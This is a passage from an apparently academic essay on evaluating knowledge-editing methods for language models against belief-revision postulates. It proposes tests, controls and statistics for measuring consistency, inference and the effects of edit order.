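Some conflicts are indirect. A model may answer no to both p and ¬p but still affirm that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that no building is in two cities. Together these imply ¬p, that the tower isn't in Rome. The tester should therefore check whether R implies ¬p and, if it does, move the edit to the conflicting class. This check works only if R is free of contradictions.

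The classification has to be repeated for every model. Yang and colleagues edited only the QAEdit questions that a model had got wrong, which left 12,715 of the 19,249 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) similarly requires, in its definition of an edit, that the model doesn't already give the new answer. Neither condition separates new facts that conflict with a model's beliefs from those about which it has no belief. For non-conflicting edits, a tester can write facts about invented people, such as Marta Veld.

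### Strict acceptance

The test for success uses every conflicting or non-conflicting edit. The edited model has to judge p, judge ¬p and complete the edit prompt in its own words, without being given any part of the answer.

strict acceptance = share of edits for which p ∈ R_p, ¬p ∉ R_p and the free completion gives the new answer

Liu and colleagues have a simpler score of this kind, rectified efficacy, which is the rate at which a model gives the new answer after "is" minus the rate at which it gives the same answer after "is not". For AlphaEdit with Llama-3 on CounterFact, the score is 95.6 − 73.1 = 22.5 percent. This is a lower limit on the share of edits that produced the new answer after "is" but not after "is not". The true share could be as high as 26.9 percent, because the new answer was absent from that many of the "is not" completions. Comparing the same answers edit by edit would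 give the exact share.

The control is a set of false statements of the same form, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Oslo". If the edited model affirms these as often as it affirms p, the edit may only have made it more likely to affirm any statement. In the true-or-false test by Liu and colleagues, the correct answer was always "true". On MQuAKE facts, Qwen2.5 classified 74.1 percent of the statements correctly after editing with EMMET, a locate-then-edit method, although efficacy was only 38.2 percent. With the other eight methods, it classified between 11.9 and 16.8 percent correctly. EMMET may have implanted the facts better than its efficacy suggests, or it may have made the model answer "true" more often. False control statements would help to distinguish these explanations.

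### One fact, two wordings

To test extensionality, the tester edits one copy of the model with wording p and another with an equivalent wording q, then compares their answers to every probe:

wording agreement = average of 1[R_p and R_q agree on x] over the probes x

Edits that conflict with the model's existing beliefs are the most useful here, because inclusion and vacuity already determine the result of edits that don't. The probes should cover the beliefs that the editor might remove, such as the tower's old location and the rule about buildings and cities.

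Not every wording will work with every editor. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) follows the field's convention of putting the object at the end of the edit sentence, which rules out "Rome is home to the Eiffel Tower". The double negation "It is not the case that the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" ends with the object, so a benchmark can pair it with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which is equivalent by logic alone.

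Two edited models may also differ because of random choices made during editing. The control is therefore to edit twice with the same wording but different random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices). If the editor has no random steps, the two resulting models will match on every probe.

A second check compares the wording of the probes with that of the edit requests. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* added two kinds of prompt to CounterFact. One puts a different subject into the edit sentence, and the other asks about a neighbouring fact while avoiding the edit's wording. If the two edited models disagree mainly on probes that share words with only one of the requests, the wording is the likely cause.

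In a hypothetical example, a tester edits 1,000 facts and asks one probe question about each. The answers match on 91 percent of the probes when the edits are worded in two different ways, and on 97 percent when the wording is the same but the random seed differs. Random variation accounts for three of the nine points of disagreement, and wording accounts for the other six.

The tester also needs to know whether six points could be chance. If the two percentages are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is

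√(0.91 × 0.09 / 1000 + 0.97 × 0.03 / 1000) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 3.9 to 8.1 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 facts, the interval would run from −0.5 to 12.5 points, and the wording might have had no effect at all.

Editing more facts is usually better than asking more questions about each one, because answers from the same edited model tend to be wrong together. Suppose the 1,000 probes came from 50 facts with 20 probes each, and the correlation between answers about the same fact was 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, as if there were only about 208 independent probes, and the interval would widen to between 1.5 and 10.5 points. The tester can also calculate the difference for each fact separately and use its variation between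 facts to calculate the interval, which accounts for both the correlation and the use of the same probes for the two percentages.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of probes. If 800 of the 1,000 probes concern distant subjects on which all the edited models agree, all the disagreements are among the other 200. On those, the models edited with different wordings disagree 45 percent of the time and the models edited with different seeds 15 percent, a difference of 30 points, compared with six across all 1,000 probes. A benchmark should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of probe.

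### Beliefs gained and lost

The tests for inclusion and vacuity mainly use non-conflicting edits. Let O be the set of probes x for which neither x nor "if p, then x" follows from R. The model has no basis for accepting the probes in O after learning p.

unwarranted beliefs = share of the probes in O that are in R_p

lost beliefs = share of the probes in R that are not in R_p

For Marta Veld, O could include "Marta Veld is a painter", "Marta Veld is not a painter" and "Marta Veld speaks Italian". The tester should include both a statement and its negation, because a model that becomes sure she isn't a painter has also formed an unwarranted belief.

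The control for unwarranted beliefs is another invented person whom no edit mentions. If the edited model also calls her a painter, the edit has probably made it more likely to invent biographies in general. If it calls only Marta Veld a painter, the edit has given it an unwarranted belief about her. Both cases violate inclusion, but they suggest different faults in the editing method.

RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, has good examples of probes for lost beliefs. Besides the preservation questions about Prince's siblings, it has a relation specificity test, which checks that the model still names the same mother for him after the edit. A benchmark based on vacuity would ask about each sibling separately, so that remembering one couldn't hide the loss of the rest. The control is the unedited model's confidence in the old belief, supposing p is true, which shows whether conditional probability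 would also justify dropping it.

If the model accepted "if p, then x" before the edit but doesn't accept x afterwards, the tester should ask about the conditional again. If the model no longer accepts the conditional, it has lost a belief, but if it still accepts both the conditional and p, it has failed to draw the conclusion, which the closure test covers.

### Contradictory pairs and triples

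The consistency test includes every edit after which the model answers yes to p, whether or not it also answers yes to ¬p. The test checks for sets of accepted statements that can't all be true, starting with the pair p and ¬p.

new contradictions = share of edits after which R_p contains a contradictory group that R did not

Checking larger groups of statements for contradictions doesn't require more questions. Twenty accepted statements form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the tester writes each probe as a logical formula once, a program can check all of these, as well as larger groups. The tester should leave out any contradictory group that contains a smaller one, to avoid counting the same contradiction many times.

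The control is to ask for the same kinds of pairs and triples about facts that nobody edited.

A model can also contradict itself within one answer. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a second language model to find answers that assert the new fact, then explicitly deny it and never return to it. The second model doesn't flag repetition or answers that waver but end by reaffirming the fact. A benchmark could apply the same instructions to the free completions from the acceptance test. This check would not detect contradictions between answers to different questions, so the pairs and triples are still necessary.

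### Inference from premises the model still holds

Each case in the closure test has an edited fact p, a background fact q and a conclusion r that follows from them. The tester asks for all three after the edit:

inference failures = (cases with p and q in R_p but r not in R_p) ÷ (cases with p and q in R_p)

The test excludes cases where the edit removed q. The control uses the same kind of inference with unedited facts. The test should use conclusions that the unedited model rejected or left open, so that the edited model can't pass by repeating an old answer.

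Writing such cases by hand is slow. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automate it. They collect facts from the public database DBpedia, use a program to find rules that the facts tend to follow, and have a language model turn these into questions. Editing methods did up to 24 percent worse on facts entailed by an edit than on the edited facts themselves.

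That gap is hard to interpret as a failure of closure. One of the rules is that a person has the same nationality as their spouse. When an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, the benchmark's expected answer is that her husband is now Australian too. Many couples have different nationalities, so a model that doesn't accept the rule can reasonably leave his citizenship unchanged. Some of the generated questions also have wrong answers. For a sample question about which college Carl Sagan studied at, the answer given is "Cornell University", where he taught.

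Moteu Ngoli and colleagues also don't check which premises the edited model holds. With GPT-2 medium on one dataset, ROME scored only 16.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer on the edited facts, and 8.7 on the entailed ones. Many of the wrong conclusions may therefore have come from failed edits. Automatically found rules could still supply candidates for a closure test if the tester kept only the cases in which the edited model affirmed the rule and the other premises.

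### Two edits together or one after the other

The two supplementary AGM postulates make it possible to test more than one edit at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them superexpansion and subexpansion, and "p ∧ q" means "p and q":

- **Superexpansion:** K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q
- **Subexpansion:** if ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q)

Camargo points out that the two supplementary postulates generalise inclusion and vacuity. If p is a tautology, revising a consistent K by p changes nothing, so the two postulates reduce to inclusion and vacuity for q.

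Suppose that q doesn't conflict with what the agent believes after accepting p, so that ¬q ∉ K∗p. Three steps then show that she should reach the same beliefs whether she hears p and q together or one after the other:

1. By superexpansion and subexpansion, K∗(p ∧ q) = (K∗p)+q.
2. By inclusion and vacuity, applied to the belief set K∗p and the input q, (K∗p)∗q = (K∗p)+q.
3. Therefore K∗(p ∧ q) = (K∗p)∗q.

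The second step assumes that the agent also follows the basic postulates when she starts from K∗p. This has to be assumed because, as Freund and Lehmann note, a postulate that uses the revision symbol more than once applies it to the same starting belief set each time. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, likewise writes that the postulates offer little guidance on sequences of changes. It doesn't matter which beliefs she would prefer to give up in the second step, because she gives up none when the input conflicts with nothing she believes.

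Editors usually receive a batch of separate facts rather than one sentence that joins them with "and". The difference should be harmless, because to accept two facts, p and q, consistently, an agent has to stop believing "not p or not q", which is the negation of "p and q".

The tester edits one copy of the model with p and q in a single batch, and another with p first and then q. The edit set contains pairs for which a model edited with p alone holds neither q nor ¬q, nor anything that implies ¬q.

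grouping agreement = average of 1[both edited models agree on x] over the probes x

The control repeats one of the two procedures with a different random seed. If the two procedures agree less with each other than the two runs of the same procedure do, that would show that the model's beliefs depend on how the edits were grouped.

Earlier experiments suggest that many editors would fail. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best on QAEdit when it made all the edits in one batch, while the fine-tuning method FT-M worked best with one edit at a time. They suspect that FT-M minimises the average error over a batch in a way that makes individual edits worse, whereas MEMIT calculates a change for each edit and then combines the changes. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), MEMIT did better on Llama-3 with several smaller batches in sequence than with one very large batch.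 The editor introduced in *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) also had higher locality when edits were made in sequence than in batches.

*K-Edit* (2025) comes closest to the proposed comparison, because it follows each edit with further edits about related facts. When it computed all the edits at once, two scores for step-by-step reasoning fell from 14.5 to 12.6 and from 17.0 to 12.7. These drops are evidence of a violation of the postulates only where the later edits didn't conflict with what the model held after the first edit. Average scores can also hide differences, since two models with the same average can answer many questions differently.

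Parikh doubts both supplementary postulates. In one of his examples, you firmly believe that your grandmother isn't taking flying lessons. You hear that either the path to your destination is blocked or she is taking lessons, and you conclude that the path is blocked. You then hear that either the path is clear or she is taking lessons, so you change your mind about the path. Together the two reports imply that she is taking lessons, but you never come to believe it. The test would exclude this pair of reports, though, because the second conflicts with what you believed after the first.

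His other example, which is more abstract, does violate superexpansion. An agent who hears the first of two "or" statements drops an unrelated belief that she would have kept if she had heard both at once. Both examples depend on statements that join two subjects with "or", and benchmark edits hardly ever have that form.

### Changing the order of edits

Most counterfactual edits conflict with what the model holds, and a second one on a different subject will normally still conflict after the first. The grouping test then doesn't apply. Parikh's axiom P2 covers this case. If K splits into two unconnected subjects, p is about one and q is about the other, then

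(K∗p)∗q = (K∗q)∗p

It follows from his relevance axiom. Let K = Cn({a, b}), where a contains everything the agent believes about the first subject and b everything about the second. Revising by p changes only the part that comes from a, and revising by q changes only the part that comes from b. The result is

(K∗p)∗q = Cn((Cn({a}) ∗₁ p) ∪ (Cn({b}) ∗₂ q))

where ∗₁ and ∗₂ are the revision operations for the two subjects. Starting with q gives the same right-hand side.

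The test compares a copy edited with p and then q with a copy edited in the reverse order:

order agreement = average of 1[both edited models agree on x] over the probes x

The control again repeats one order with a different random seed. To check that the subjects are unconnected, the tester can ask the unedited model whether supposing p would change its answers about the subject of q, and whether supposing q would change its answers about the subject of p.

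Each pair should combine a conflicting edit with a non-conflicting one. The trivial update discards every old belief when an edit conflicts with any of them. Suppose the conflicting edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the other adds Marta Veld's birthplace. If the birthplace is added first, the tower edit erases it. If the tower edit comes first, the birthplace survives. If both edits conflicted with old beliefs, the first would erase the belief that the second conflicts with, and the model would end up with only the two new facts in either order. A benchmark containing only such pairs would therefore miss an editor that discards every old belief.

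In *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) measured how the order of edits affects efficacy. They applied the same zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B in ten batches, using 100 random orders. The editor was a mixture-of-experts adaptor, which adds several small networks and a router that chooses between them. Efficacy varied by more than 20 points across orders, and with only 100 edits it ranged from about 30 to 90.

Shuffling also changed which edits shared a batch, however, and Wang and Li found that efficacy was higher when edits were similar within a batch and dissimilar across batches. Part of the variation may therefore come from how the edits were grouped rather than from their order. Keeping the batches fixed and changing only their order would separate the two effects.

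Parikh also discusses a stronger axiom, suggested by Konstantinos Georgatos, which requires revising by p and q in either order to give the same result as K∗(p ∧ q). He shows that it is compatible with the six basic postulates and his own axiom. A benchmark that adopted it could compare the results of making two unconnected edits in either order with the result of making them together, whether or not the edits conflict with the model's beliefs.

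### What a finite test can show

Tests can find violations of the postulates, but no finite list of probes can prove that an editor satisfies them, because the postulates apply to every statement in a language. Five basic sentences can be true or false in 32 combinations, so they can form 2³² (about 4.3 billion) statements that aren't logically equivalent.

If 300 independent probes turn up no violations, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below about 1 percent, because an editor with a 1 percent rate would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. This bound applies only to probes like the ones in the sample, so 300 questions about cities reveal little about how an editor handles birth dates.

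Whether an edit counts as violating a postulate depends on the rule for deciding what the model accepts, so the tester should use at least two rules, for example yes-or-no judgements and free completions scored by another model. A failure under both is better evidence against the editor than a failure under one. Using two rules still doesn't establish what the model believed before the edit. The likely beliefs of a model trained on generated text, like the one Hase and colleagues built, would be easier to work out, but results for a small artificial model may not carry over to a large one.

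The tests also need seven edited copies of the model for each pair of facts, p and q, where a standard benchmark needs one. One copy is edited with p, one with p and a different seed, one with p reworded, and one with p and q together. Two more are edited with p and q in sequence, one in each order, and the last repeats one of those orders with another seed. With 200 pairs, 50 probes and a negation for each probe, the tester has to collect 140,000 answers from 1,400 edited models for every editor.

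This is manageable for fast editors. Yang and colleagues made at least 10,000 separate edits per dataset, each to a fresh copy of the original model. Methods such as synthetic document finetuning, which trains on 40,000 documents per fact, would need far more compute. For these, a tester could run the order and grouping tests on a small sample of pairs, but the confidence intervals would be wider.

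### Why the scores should stay separate

Editing papers often combine their metrics into one number. The final score in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality, which penalises a low value more than an ordinary average does. The combined score still doesn't show which metric is weak. Scores of 99, 99 and 60 have a harmonic mean of about 81, and so do three scores of 81.

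An average would be even more misleading with tests based on the postulates. The table shows how three useless editors would do on these tests. "Not counted" means the test has no cases for that editor.

| Test | Changes nothing | Forgets everything in a conflict | Makes the model accept every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict acceptance | fails | passes | fails |
| Two wordings | passes | passes | passes |
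| Unwarranted beliefs | passes | passes | fails |
| Lost beliefs | passes | passes | passes |
| New contradictions | not counted | passes | fails |
| Inference | not counted | passes | passes |
| Together or in sequence | passes | passes | not counted |
| Order | passes | fails | passes |

The editor that forgets everything passes seven of the eight tests, and the editor that changes nothing passes five of the six in which it is counted, so an average would give both a high score. But the postulates are separate requirements, and an agent who contradicts herself is no more rational for treating equivalent wordings alike. The benchmark must also keep locality, because it would detect the first editor's forgetting much more directly than the order test would.

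When Pohl and colleagues scored models on RippleEdits by looking for the right answer in generated text, the unedited GPT-J got 54.3 percent, more than any of the four editors they tested. The benchmark combines questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should stay the same, and an unedited model does well on the second kind.

The scores also cover different sets of cases. The inference test counts only cases where the model accepted the edit and still holds the premises. An editor that fails on difficult facts therefore faces an easier inference test than one that succeeds on them. The benchmark should report the number of cases for each score and compare editors on inference using only the cases that count for all of them.
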